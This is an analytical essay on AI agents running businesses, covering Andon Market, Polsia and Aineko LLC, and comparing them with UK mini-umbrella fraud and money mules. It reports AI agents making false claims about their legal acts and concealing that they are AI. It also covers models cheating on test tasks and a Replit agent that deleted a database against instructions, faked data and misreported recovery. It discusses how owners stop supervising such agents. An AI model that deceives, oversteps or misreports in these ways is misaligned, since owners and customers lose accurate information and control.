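Some of Luna's mistakes were harmless. It told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it didn't at the time, kept ordering candles, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after making a mistake in a drop-down menu. Other mistakes would have driven customers away from an ordinary shop. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Luna tried to run the shop without price tags, so that customers would have to phone it for prices. The staff ignored this and labelled the goods. Luna also priced a book at $48 although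 the publisher's label underneath showed $25.

Luna also made false statements about its own legal position. It claimed to have signed the lease, but the founders had signed it. Andon Market's website called the shop "AI-owned" and gave Luna the title "Owner". In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna called itself the shop's owner but also said, correctly, that Andon Labs owned all of it. A supplier who wanted to know who was liable for an unpaid bill would have found the state registry or the lease more reliable than Luna.

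#### The money

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported at the time that Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By late April the shop had lost around $13,000, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The founders were right about the forecast, and after about four months just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Luna had sold 800 products for about $25,000, while the computing power to run Luna had cost about $26,000.

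The shop kept only part of its sales revenue, because it had to buy the goods it sold. Luna told Sherwood News that it was aiming for an average margin in the mid-30s. At a 35 percent margin, $25,000 of sales would leave $8,750, about a third of the computing bill. The shop would have needed about $74,000 of sales to pay for computing, before rent or wages.

The balance also seems to leave out some costs, which somebody must be paying separately. If the takings went into the same account, about $63,000 went out of it in four months. Rent and computing account for $56,000 of that, and the remaining $7,000 couldn't have paid for the stock and two full-time workers in San Francisco. An employee told Axios (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*) that the project's backers would cover rent and operations for three years so that the AI could learn without pressure to make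 a profit, terms that few passive owners would offer.

#### Who decides

Petersson told *Fortune* that Andon Labs' businesses run without a single human decision-maker, but accounts of the human role differ. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. Luna told Sherwood News that it needs the board's approval for large purchases, policy changes and changes to opening hours, though Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* lists opening hours among the things Luna has authority over. An SFGATE reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that humans have to rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes.

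Much of this comes from Luna, which has been wrong about its own position before, but its examples are specific enough to be informative. It kept reordering bottled water until Leah Stamm, who handles financial approvals at Andon Labs, asked whether the shop needed any. Luna then cancelled the order and offered tap water. Stamm had also complained that Luna was referring too many decisions to the humans. So Andon Labs does correct Luna, but some of the corrections push it to decide more by itself.

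The shop workers make decisions too. One of them, Felix Carson, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Carson doesn't always do what Luna asks, for instance if going to the back room would leave nobody watching the shop floor. He still considers Luna a decent manager.

The clearest record of who does what comes from a dismissal in August. A worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged more training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans at the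 lab reviewed and carried out. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna was too quick to fill the vacancy, recommending somebody who had missed their first interview.

If Andon Labs had been a passive owner, nobody would have told Luna to look for the policy. The worker would probably have kept the job, and the shop would have kept opening late, perhaps until the money ran out. The business would have been worse, but an AI agent would still have been running it.

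#### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), the company signed the lease and gave an agent called Mona a budget and authority to run the place. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the company says Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

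The café has also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Like the shop, it was still losing money in September. Andon Labs expects both to make a profit eventually and reports that they improve with each better model.

### Polsia

Andon Labs watches its agents closely for its research. Polsia's customers have no such reason to watch theirs, and the service is designed to require little of them.

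A customer gives Polsia an idea for a business, and its agents build the product, fix bugs, answer the business's customers and run advertisements. The founder, Ben Broca, told Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, that the agents work every night and then email the customer a report on what they did, what they plan to do the next day and how the business is doing. Polsia charges $50 a month plus 20 percent of the business's revenue, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, which calls the founder Ben Cera.

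If the service works as he describes, it comes very close to offering passive ownership by subscription. A subscriber could lose interest and forget to cancel, as people do with gym memberships, and the service would go on advertising and selling things on their behalf.

Broca told Mixergy that Polsia, less than two months after launch, had a run rate of almost $800,000, and in March 2026 he put it at $4.5 million. A run rate is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. If all of it came from $50 subscriptions, Polsia would have grown from about 1,300 paying customers to 7,500. The true numbers could be lower, since Polsia also takes a share of its customers' revenue.

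These figures are Polsia's own revenue. They don't show that AI-run businesses succeed, because a customer pays the $50 whether or not the business sells anything. If a tenth of the $4.5 million came from the 20 percent share, the customers' businesses would have combined sales of $2.25 million a year, or about $330 each, which is less than the $600 that each customer pays in subscriptions. The tenth is only a guess, but most of these businesses would be very small even if the fraction were much higher. Polsia itself isn't an example of passive ownership either, because Broca is its only employee and plainly runs it.

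Polsia's customers may not be passive. Broca expects Polsia's revenue to be fairly stable because users are so engaged. Customers who write to their agents several times a day would be running their businesses roughly as the first kind of owner runs the translation company. Garfinkle's article doesn't give a figure for how often they write, and an average wouldn't show how many owners are passive. If one customer in ten sent 50 messages a day and the rest sent none, the average would be five a day, even though nine owners in ten would be passive.

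Polsia's use of the word "company" may also mislead. A website that sells something is a business, but it is a legal entity only if somebody registers it as one. Some of these customers may be sole traders, to whom the beneficial ownership questions don't apply.

### Did Manfred form its own company?

ClawBank builds financial services for AI agents. On 1 May 2026 it announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio and obtained a tax number from the IRS. According to JBizNews, ClawBank claims that nobody directly instructed Manfred to do this and that no AI agent had done it before. Manfred had already written in a manifesto that it had a bank account.

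An agent could certainly have filled in the forms, as agents connected to Stripe already can. It is doubtful that Manfred did so "by itself", because the responsible party on the tax form has to be a human being, so a truthful application would have included a person's name. If the application named only Manfred, it was false, and the tax number shows only that nobody noticed the false entry.

JBizNews doesn't identify the person, and ClawBank's announcement relies on the Ohio registration, which doesn't settle the question. The obvious candidate is someone at ClawBank, such as its founder, Justice Conder, but that is a guess.

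The evidence for the bank account is even weaker, because it consists of the agent's own manifesto. Luna claimed to have signed a lease that two humans had signed, so an agent's claims about its own legal acts are weak evidence without documents. Manfred claimed to have the account before Aineko LLC existed, so it can't originally have been in that company's name. If it was an ordinary US bank account, it must have belonged to some other person or company that had passed the bank's checks.

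The claim that Manfred formed the company "without direct instruction" also deserves some scepticism. ClawBank based Manfred partly on the hero of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, and in the manifesto Manfred boasts of having designed corporate constitutions. An agent with that character and access to financial tools didn't need much prompting to form a company. ClawBank also had a commercial reason to publicise the company's formation, since the same announcement offered the service to other agents on its system.

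So the Manfred case probably does involve a human, who seems to have let an agent take the company's first step as well as the later ones. If so, it is a case of passive ownership, and the person on the tax form is responsible for a company they may not have asked for.

### The cases compared

| Case | Legal owner | Who makes the decisions | Steps that needed a human | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
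| Project Vend | No separate company reported. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the trial. | The agent | Physical work, and help when the agent went wrong | Anthropic or Andon Labs |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Luna for most things, Andon Labs for major ones, and sometimes the shop workers | Signing the lease, getting permits, funding the account, employing staff, carrying out the dismissal | Andon Labs |
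| Stockholm café | Presumably Andon Labs | Mona, with staff catching some errors | Signing the lease, preparing food | Andon Labs |
| A Polsia customer's business | Presumably the customer | Polsia's agents, starting from the customer's idea | Supplying the idea, paying, and passing any identity checks | The customer, Polsia, or a firm that handles the payments |
| Aineko LLC | Not public | Manfred, according to ClawBank | Somebody had to be the responsible party for the tax number | Probably ClawBank, and whoever legally controls the company |

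In the real businesses, many of the steps that legally required a human came at the beginning. A passive owner would complete these properly, with his own signature and passport. Most of the later human help, such as asking about the bottled water, was optional.

### Which businesses can run this way now

An AI agent can run a vending machine business without the owner making decisions. The business sells a few products to people who mostly know what they want, and the best models were already running one at a profit a year ago. Petersson told *Fortune* that simple operations suit AI agents best. He estimated that AI could fully replace the humans in a vending business in "zero years", at a company like Walmart in two and in health care in five. He has a stake in the answer, but the order seems right.

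An AI agent can keep a shop or café open and make most of the decisions without the owner, but the business loses money and depends on staff who know when to ignore the agent's instructions.

The translation company falls between the two, probably nearer the vending machine. Its product is text, which language models produce well, and it has no lease or stove. It also doesn't need an awning permit, which Luna never managed to get. But Luna also forgot a policy it had written, and an agent that forgot a promise to a law firm could do the translation company real harm. None of these trials tested a business that sells professional work to clients who might sue.

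The supervised trials could overstate or understate how well an agent would run a business without supervision. Andon Labs corrected its agents and covered costs that would have closed an ordinary business sooner, so the trials make the agents look better than they would alone. But it also chose an expensive street, invited the press, and was still using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, two months after Anthropic had released the more capable Claude Fable 5. A newer model running a business with lower costs might need far less correction.

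The trials are better evidence that an owner can neglect an AI-run business than that the business would make a profit. Andon Market's balance fell by about $9,500 a month. At that rate, $100,000 would last more than ten months, and an owner who checked only when the money ran out would make no decisions in that time. A company that paid no rent could last much longer on the same money.

None of the trials had a deceived owner, since Andon Labs and Polsia's customers all knew they were dealing with an AI. The closest evidence is that Luna chose not to tell job applicants it was an AI unless they asked directly, which Andon Labs flagged as behaviour it needed to guard against. Inventing a woman in Lisbon and keeping up the story for months is a much more elaborate deception than keeping quiet in an interview, so it is still unclear whether an agent would do that without a human fraudster behind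 it.

Better evidence about passive owners may come soon. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it would let other people hand their businesses to Pion, the system behind its own trials. Pion's agents can use email, a phone, a browser and a bank account, and customers join through a waiting list. According to the company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". But Andon Labs also accepts that large numbers of neglected AI-run businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that somebody must build strong automatic monitoring first. Some of Pion's customers, who unlike Andon Labs won't be running an experiment, will presumably stop reading their email.

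## Whether a passive or deceived owner would notice

An owner who has stopped reading his email might still find out that his business is in trouble if the bank phones him or an angry customer looks up his address. People who trust the human behind a company accept that he leaves daily decisions to an AI agent, but they expect him to notice serious trouble and step in.

AI-run businesses are too new to provide much direct evidence. The closest comparison is people who fronted companies for other humans, and Britain has had tens of thousands of them.

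### Directors who pressed "authorise"

Britain gives small employers tax breaks. The Employment Allowance cuts a company's National Insurance, a payroll tax, by a few thousand pounds a year. The VAT flat rate scheme lets a small firm pay a fixed percentage of its turnover, which can let it keep part of the sales tax it charged its customers. A firm that employs thousands of temporary workers gets the allowance only once and is too big for the flat rate scheme.

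From about spring 2016, organisers got around this by spreading workers across thousands of "mini-umbrella" companies, each claiming the tax breaks separately. To pass as independent businesses, the companies needed their own directors. The BBC's *Thousands recruited to front UK firms in 'tax dodge'* reports that organisers created more than 48,000 of these companies in five years and recruited more than 40,000 people from the Philippines to front them.

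Tax Policy Associates' *The outrageous £50m tax scheme that was KC-approved* (2023) estimates that each company saved at least £5,000 a year (£3,000 in National Insurance and £2,000 in VAT on fees of £20,000). That comes to £50 million a year for one group of 10,000 companies. Two independent researchers traced another 55,000 that looked similar, which would bring the total to at least £300 million. HMRC, the UK tax authority, put the loss at over £260 million in a test case about four of the companies. The First-tier Tribunal's decision in that case, *Elphysic Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), records in detail what the directors thought they were doing.

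Each company began with a British director, whom recruiters typically found through Facebook and replaced within weeks. One recruiter promised in a post that the work was "100% legit" and wouldn't affect income, tax or benefits. A woman who had briefly been the director of 24 companies told HMRC in 2022 that she had thought she was just signing contracts online. She learned from HMRC's letters that she had been a director, more than three years after she became one. Another woman believed she had filled in a survey for £75. She was the director of about 58 companies, and had thrown their post away because it didn't have her name on it. A third had signed up her husband as the director of 58 companies without telling him.

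A Filipino director then took over each company and its shares. Facebook advertisements for Compass Star, the firm that placed these directors, offered 10,000 pesos a year (about £150) for part-time work from home. One post compared the job to a secretary's. But Compass Star officially told new directors to use their own judgment and not to let others control their powers, which is close to what British company law requires.

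The directors chose their companies from a list on the recruiter's app. One liked the name Elphysic, another picked Rosscana because it was easy to pronounce, and a third found only one company available. They then accepted a pre-filled basket of services, including a back-office firm to handle payroll and tax returns. After that, they mostly approved documents online. Tax Policy Associates describes a portal that prompted them to click an "authorise" button whenever the organisers wanted the company to do something.

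Four of these directors gave evidence, and the tribunal found them credible. None had ever refused to approve a document. One said she authorised documents because they were accurate. Another said she always checked first, but she had signed a contract with the wrong back-office firm in March 2021 and didn't correct it until July 2023. A director who spoke to the BBC couldn't remember his company's name and didn't know what it did.

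Some of them tried to do the job properly. Elphysic spent £1,600 on training discs, and the director of another company said she had also done her own research on the government's website. But most of what they saw of their companies came through channels the organisers had chosen.

HMRC accepted that these directors neither knew nor should have known about the fraud. But the tribunal said it might well have decided otherwise if HMRC had argued the point and questioned the directors about it, given how they got the job and how few real decisions they made.

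Distance and inexperience can't explain all of this. A company that supplied workers to agencies had a British director, a former science teacher who spent about 15 hours a week checking its suppliers. She didn't know that its turnover over the previous two years had been £61 million.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Some of the workers noticed before their directors did. A man at a Covid testing centre told the BBC that his first payslip came from a company he had never heard of. He looked it up and found that it was only a month older than his job and had a director in the Philippines. In June 2020 a teaching assistant in Wolverhampton demanded to know why a Scottish construction company employed her, copying in her Member of Parliament. At one building where the organisers had rented a room, hundreds of letters arrived from HMRC and the company registry, annoying the other tenants.

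Each of these people saw one odd employer or address, but the *Guardian* reported on an early group of companies in 2016 and 2017, according to Tax Policy Associates. The model kept growing despite that reporting and a warning from HMRC as early as 2015 that schemes to exploit the Employment Allowance didn't work.

HMRC eventually uncovered the scheme through data. In 2019 an analyst studying non-resident directors noticed that many Filipinos had companies at the same British addresses. His list grew to 42,678 companies at 203 addresses, an average of 210 at each. HMRC's web records linked the registration of 28,493 companies to 17 browser cookies, small files that identify a device. Staff on the employers' helpline had also learned to recognise the callers who registered the companies, partly by the barking dogs and what sounded like chickens in the background.

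On 30 April 2021, five years after the first Filipino directors took office, HMRC sent about 22,000 letters cancelling VAT registrations and removing the tax breaks. Thousands more followed in January 2022. Rosscana had held its registration for almost 23 months before HMRC cancelled it, and Elphysic for ten. HMRC didn't consult the directors first. One officer testified that he had opened 20 enquiries in other cases and received no responses.

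The courts are still deciding how much a director's ignorance matters. The First-tier Tribunal held that HMRC couldn't cancel a company's VAT registration unless its directors knew, or should have known, about the fraud. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in *Elphysic Limited v The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2025). According to Six Pump Court's *Upper Tribunal dismisses Appeal in landmark labour market tax fraud case* (2025), a notice from the chambers of HMRC's barrister, more than 18,000 companies had brought similar appeals. The Court of Appeal will hear the case on 14 December 2026, according to the Case Tracker for Civil Appeals' *Elphysic Limited and others v The Commissioners*. If the Upper Tribunal's ruling stands, HMRC can cancel the VAT registration of a company used for fraud even if its owner noticed nothing.

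ICAEW's *Review supply chains for mini umbrella companies, says HMRC* (2025) reports that HMRC was still writing to recruitment agencies in September 2025 to ask them to look for mini umbrella companies in their supply chains and remove them. HMRC's *Mini umbrella company fraud* lists warning signs for agencies and workers, such as odd company names and frequent changes of employer, but has no advice for the companies' directors.

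### People who open a company for a lover or an employer

Unlike the mini-umbrella directors, who knew they were working for strangers, victims of romance scams think they are helping someone they love. A 2019 warning from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, *Cyber Actors Use Online Dating Sites To Conduct Confidence/Romance Fraud*, describes how some of these scams develop. After building trust for a few months, the scammer mentions a promising business with investors ready to pay. The scammer says the investors need a US account and asks the victim to open one, or to register an LLC in the victim's own name, and then to pass on the money that arrives. The case of the man who set up the translation company with a woman in Lisbon is similar in many ways.

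Job scams can work the same way. The U.S. Secret Service tells job seekers to be suspicious if an employer asks them to register a company and open a business bank account. The Week's *New cyber scam warning* (2026) describes a syndicate that offered people in India remote jobs and told them to open new bank accounts and hand over the cards and documents. Couriers carried these, hidden in clothing, to the Philippines. The recruits had passed the bank's identity check themselves, but somebody else used the accounts.

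Rough official figures suggest that many money mules don't know they are moving criminal money. In a 2024 campaign against more than 3,000 mules, US agencies sent about 2,970 warning letters and charged more than 20 people with knowingly moving criminal money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*. A letter doesn't prove that the recipient was innocent, because agencies may also choose letters when a prosecution would cost much more.

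In Britain, members of the fraud-prevention service Cifas recorded over 22,000 money-mule cases in 2025, some of which involved business accounts. They recorded more than 13,000 in the first half of 2026, up 69 percent on the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). People under 30 made up 57 percent of the cases. These totals include mules who knew what they were doing, and they don't show how many people had opened a company.

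The UK government's *Lived experiences of money muling* is more useful on how such arrangements end, because everyone interviewed had been an unwitting mule. Some stopped dealing with the recruiter when they lost trust, some were stopped by the bank or the police, and a few made one transfer and were never asked for another. So deceived people do sometimes notice, but such interviews can't include anyone who still hasn't. Most of these people were also involved only briefly, whereas a deceived owner might run a company for years.

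A scheme can continue after a bank closes an account. According to the FBI's romance-scam warning, the scammer then either has the victim open another account or starts on a new victim. Alerting the account holder doesn't always work either. IC3's *Money Mules* describes people who start out unaware, hear from bank staff that something is wrong, and keep opening accounts.

### How closely people watch their agents

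A passive owner is better able to notice problems than the mini-umbrella directors were, because he chose the agent and can check its work whenever he likes. Programmers who use AI agents are in a similar position, and there is some evidence about how often they check.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed.

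That is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but someone has to be watching. A programmer often has the agent's work on screen and can run the program to see if it works. The translation company's owner checks a bank balance once a month and may not read the languages his company works in.

Asking owners for approval more often may not help much. In its 2026 account of Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic reported that users had approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but people who approve nearly every request can easily start approving out of habit.

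Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews experiments in which people who had other work to do failed to notice an automated system's mistakes. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't prevent it. A good AI agent could be harder to supervise than one that makes mistakes every week, because six months of good work gives the owner a reason to stop checking.

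### What agents tell the people they work for

If the agent always reported its work accurately, an owner who rarely checked could still catch up quickly. Current agents don't always do this, and some do it far more reliably than others.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 with results from 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. An agent that fakes a result and hands it over usually leaves somebody believing that it did the work, although cheating on a task is not the same as lying to an owner.

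If the translation agent does 50 jobs a month and cheats at the rates in Gray Swan's tests, the chance of at least one faked job in a month would be about one in three with GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly nine in ten with Claude Fable 5.2. The test scenarios weren't about translation, so the real rates could be very different. Still, an owner who doesn't know which model his agent runs on can't tell which end of that range is closer to his own risk.

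In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes, and it also produced fake data. It then told him that he couldn't restore the database. This was false, and Lemkin found out only because he was there and tried to restore it anyway. Agents have improved a lot since then.

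Agents also make false statements about legal matters, as Andon Market's agent did when it claimed to have signed the shop's lease. And a report can mislead without containing anything false. The translation agent could truthfully write that sales rose 12 percent in June and leave out that most of those sales were now for legal documents.

### When the agent writes the owner's only reports

Polsia's customers get a nightly email about their business from the agents that run it. Even a conscientious owner who read every email would know only what the agents had told him. The mini-umbrella directors had the same difficulty, because however carefully they read a tax return, they had no separate record to compare it with.

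The bank balance is at least a separate record, though a limited one. If the translation agent takes $1,000 in advance from each of 20 clients and then fails to deliver the work, the balance still rises by $20,000. This would look like the company's best month so far to an owner who checks only the balance, even though the company now owes 20 translations or refunds.

He would learn more from people and institutions that have their own dealings with the company. The table lists the main ones.

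| Source | What it could tell the owner | Why he might not hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | An unusual payment, a new payee, a low balance | The alerts go to an inbox that the agent manages |
| Tax office | A missing return or unpaid tax | The letters go to a mail service that scans them for the agent |
| Freelancers and employees | Late pay, strange instructions, a change in the work | They have contact details only for the agent |
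| Customers | Bad translations, broken promises, leaked documents | They complain to the agent, which apologises and closes the case |
| Payment processor | Disputed payments, refunds that need approval | He ignores the requests |
| Suppliers and landlords | Unpaid bills, odd orders | The agent pays them late but just in time |

None of these sources requires the owner to understand AI or read a log, but nearly all of them depend on whose contact details the company has given out. The mini-umbrella organisers exploited this by moving each company's official address to a "virtual office", where people earned £100 to £250 a month to open, photograph and upload the post. A passive owner who gives his agent the company's inbox and a mail-scanning account sets up much the same system, though only for convenience.

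If an owner keeps his own phone number on the bank account and his home address on the tax registration, some bad news can reach him without going through the agent, but he has to open the letters. The woman who thought she had filled in a survey still had several unopened letters when HMRC called.

### A partner who can explain the letter

A deceived owner may get the same warnings but misread them, because he can ask the partner who is deceiving him what they mean. A man whose address served as a virtual office for 98 mini-umbrella companies had an email telling him not to worry if HMRC came to the door, because it was only a postal address and he wouldn't be liable for anything. An agent posing as the woman in Lisbon could send a similar reassurance about a letter from the bank, within seconds and at any hour.

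There is little evidence of agents deceiving owners in this way on their own initiative, but chatbots have encouraged people in false beliefs that cost them a lot of money. In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported on an IT consultant in Amsterdam who came to believe that the ChatGPT character he talked to had become conscious, and put about €100,000 into a start-up based on that belief. Unlike the man with a partner in Lisbon, he knew he was talking to software, but his case shows that a chatbot can help draw someone into funding a business on a false premise even when no fraudster collects the money.

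A deceived owner's friends and relatives may help him more than the bank does, since they can ask why he has never met his business partner. Video calls used to be a fairly good test of whether such a partner existed, but they are a poor one now that software can generate a convincing face and voice.

### Where the comparison with human fraud breaks down

Human organisers want the money, so it leaves the company. Elphysic took in about £42,000 from customers over nearly two years. Most of it went on employee costs such as wages and payroll taxes, most of the rest went to firms on the recruiter's recommended list, and the closing balance was £1. Victims and banks are especially likely to notice missing money, and investigators can follow it to a person. An AI agent that acts alone may have no use for the profits and leave them in the company. An investigator who followed the money would then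 find the owner, who would have little reason to ask how the company earned it.

A passive owner has a stake that the mini-umbrella directors never had, because he loses his own savings if the business fails. The directors received the same 10,000 pesos however their companies did. He can also look at the account whenever he likes, so he would probably notice if the business were losing his money quickly. If his balance fell by $9,500 a month, as Andon Market's did, he would see that something was wrong even if he checked only once a month.

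The argument that an owner would notice is much weaker when the business makes money at somebody else's expense. An agent that underpays freelancers or holds on to clients' deposits makes the balance look better. The owner may be legally responsible for some of this, but that won't worry him if he doesn't know about the claims.

The authorities would also find such a business harder to spot. HMRC caught the mini-umbrella companies because thousands of them shared the same addresses, devices and callers. A single translation company with its own address and laptop would not show that pattern. Its bank would see ordinary payments from ordinary clients, and its tax returns might well be filed earlier than when a human did them. The owner's best chance of finding out would probably be a complaint from a client or freelancer who knew he existed and could reach him without going through the agent.

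## Whether agentic payment tools widen the gap

The owner of the translation company could have neglected it even without payment tools made for AI agents, because software has charged cards, paid bills and sent invoices for years. The new tools widen the gap in identity checks only if they make passive ownership cheaper, let one person own more companies, or reduce how often a human has to act.

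### What software could already do

If the owner had started the company in 2020, he could have connected a billing program to his payment processor, stored a card with each supplier and given a bookkeeper his bank password. Money would have moved every day without him. But the software would have followed fixed rules, so if a law firm complained about a late translation, a person would have had to read the complaint and decide whether to give a refund.

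An AI agent can make that decision and act on it without a special tool, by using the same stored card or password, as some agents evidently do. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported in October 2026 that large US banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, some of them attempting transactions. The banks struggle to tell these agents from humans.

The legal effect of sharing a password isn't new either. Under Citi's (2026) online agreement, the bank carries out any instruction given with a customer's login details, regardless of who is using them. Citi updated the agreement in November to add a section on AI agents, but the rule on login details is in a different section and applies equally to a bookkeeper.

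A tool built for agents, such as Stripe's agent key, is usually better than a shared password because it has limits and keeps a log.

### A company in one conversation

Some firms now combine payment tools with the steps that come before them. Meow, which also sells cards for agents, launched such a service in May 2026. Arvanaghi (2026) writes in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent can take its owner through forming a company, opening an account, issuing a card and sending the first invoice in one chat. Arvanaghi concedes that people could already form companies online, but presents the combination as new.

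*Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026), also published by Meow, describes a human owner who still chooses the company's type, state and name, states who the beneficial owner is, and verifies their identity through Plaid, a financial technology firm. The process takes about fifteen minutes for a simple Delaware LLC. Grasshopper Bank provides the banking services.

Meow keeps the identity check, but the owner may no longer deal with any other human. Arvanaghi contrasts the service with "three forms and a phone call to their accountant". The accountant might have asked what the company was for and who would run it. Many people already used online services without speaking to anyone, so the loss of human contact is easy to exaggerate. It matters most for a deceived owner, whose only guide through the process could be the agent that is misleading him.

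Forming an LLC still takes fifteen minutes and states still charge filing fees, so Crawford exaggerates in claiming that the time and cost "went to zero" with the launch. A passive owner probably saves more by not having to hire a manager, but that saving comes from AI agents in general and would exist without Meow.

#### Why an owner might want ten companies

Crawford recommends that most people who run two or more agents set up a separate LLC for each one, partly to keep each agent's income and expenses in their own accounts, and partly so that an agent that malfunctions or falls under an attacker's control can reach only its own company's money. If the translation company's owner split his $40,000 equally among ten companies, one such agent could lose $4,000 of it. Crawford doesn't recommend this for agents that do nearly the same job for the same customers.

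The remaining reason is to limit liability. A customer who sues over one agent's mistake can normally recover money only from that agent's company, as long as the owner keeps the companies properly separate. This protects the owner at the expense of anyone his companies harm. The taxi owner in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* used the same arrangement.

Splitting the business also gives the owner less reason to check on the agent. In the earlier example of a client's leak, checking took $5,000 worth of his time and saved him $1,200 in expected losses. With only $4,000 in each company, checking one saves him $120. Even if that took a tenth of the time, the time would be worth $500, so he would still be better off not checking.

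### One identity check for many companies

Naïve, a startup that sells services for what it calls autonomous businesses, goes further than Meow in reducing the human's part. Naïve's *Introducing /kyc* describes a process in which the person behind a business opens a link, uploads a government ID, takes a selfie and gives consent. A firm called Footprint runs the identity check. The service also screens the person against sanctions lists and sends any match to a human reviewer.

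Later companies can then rely on the same check of that person. Naïve suggests "Verify a founder once, form ten companies" as one use, and it charges a reduced rate for reusing a check within 12 months. It calls the verified person an "Employee", even though that person may own the business.

Reusing the check does little harm to its original purpose, because the founder's face and passport are the same for the tenth company as for the first. FinCEN used similar reasoning in February 2026 when it ended routine repeat checks on existing customers. But each new company is legally a new customer, so a US bank must still establish who owns it. Naïve suggests sharing its file with the bank to avoid a duplicate check, but the bank remains responsible for its own compliance and might refuse the file.

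Whether the founder must approve each new company matters more for passive ownership, because a founder who approves each one at least knows how many he has. Naïve's announcement doesn't describe an approval step. If a founder passed the check in January, an agent might therefore form another company in June without his noticing, though the state, the tax office or the bank could still require his signature.

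Naïve also presents the check as proof that "a real human principal stood behind every autonomous-business action". The check proves only that a person passed it on a particular day, not that they approved any later action, such as a refund.

People fronted many companies at once long before these services existed. One woman was the director of about 58 mini-umbrella companies. But those arrangements took organisers, recruiters and people willing to sign. An ordinary owner who follows Crawford's advice could use his own passport to form ten companies in two and a half hours, for a lawful purpose.

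The same services could make such an owner easier to spot. HMRC's analyst had to piece together the mini-umbrella network from shared addresses and devices, whereas Naïve links each company to a verified person from the start. If Naïve checked its own records, it could see that one man owned 58 companies. FinCEN couldn't do this for US companies, because it no longer collects their owners' names. So a private firm may now hold a better record of company ownership than the government does, although its customers can also form companies elsewhere.

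### Ten companies and ten minutes a day

In response to the worry that an agent might send money to the wrong place, Arvanaghi stresses that agents using Meow "cannot move money unilaterally" by default. The owner can switch wires and ordinary bank transfers on or off, cap each transaction or the daily total, and require approval for some payments. The owner completes sensitive actions through a secure link outside the chat, and Meow records agents' and humans' actions in the same log.

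These controls are useful for one company. But suppose the owner has ten, each making 40 payments a day, and approves every payment himself. At 30 seconds each, the 400 daily approvals would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than he spent forming all ten companies.

He would probably give this up within a week. If he sets a threshold that sends him only 5 percent of payments, he has 20 a day to approve, which takes ten minutes. The other 380 go through without his approval. If they average $50, that is $19,000 a day, or $570,000 over a 30-day month.

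Most of those payments may be ordinary. But a threshold based on size sends the owner the largest payments, which may be the ones he already expects, such as taxes. He doesn't see the first small payment to a new freelancer, a subscription nobody uses, or a large purchase that the agent has split into smaller ones.

Like a spending cap, a threshold misses decisions that involve no payment, such as withholding a freelancer's wages or promising a client a translation by Friday.

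This may be better or worse than before, depending on what the agent replaced. If a billing program used to charge a stored card without the owner's approval, spending ten minutes a day approving payments gives him more control. But if a human bookkeeper used to make all 400 payments, the bookkeeper saw each one and might have asked him about any that looked strange.

Meow's default of requiring approval for payments also protects a passive owner. If he ignores the requests, the payments don't go out, suppliers complain, and he may have to take notice. But he can change the settings, and the owners most annoyed by the requests probably need them most.

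### The banks that keep outside agents out

The largest US banks have taken almost the opposite approach to Meow. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that they announced restrictions in October 2026, a month after Meta launched its AI assistant Muse. JPMorgan warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents" and barred outside agents from client accounts until its own protective tools are ready. Bank of America argued that a human should approve money leaving an account, and limited agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can still give some providers read-only access.

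The investment firm Charles Schwab took the same position and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

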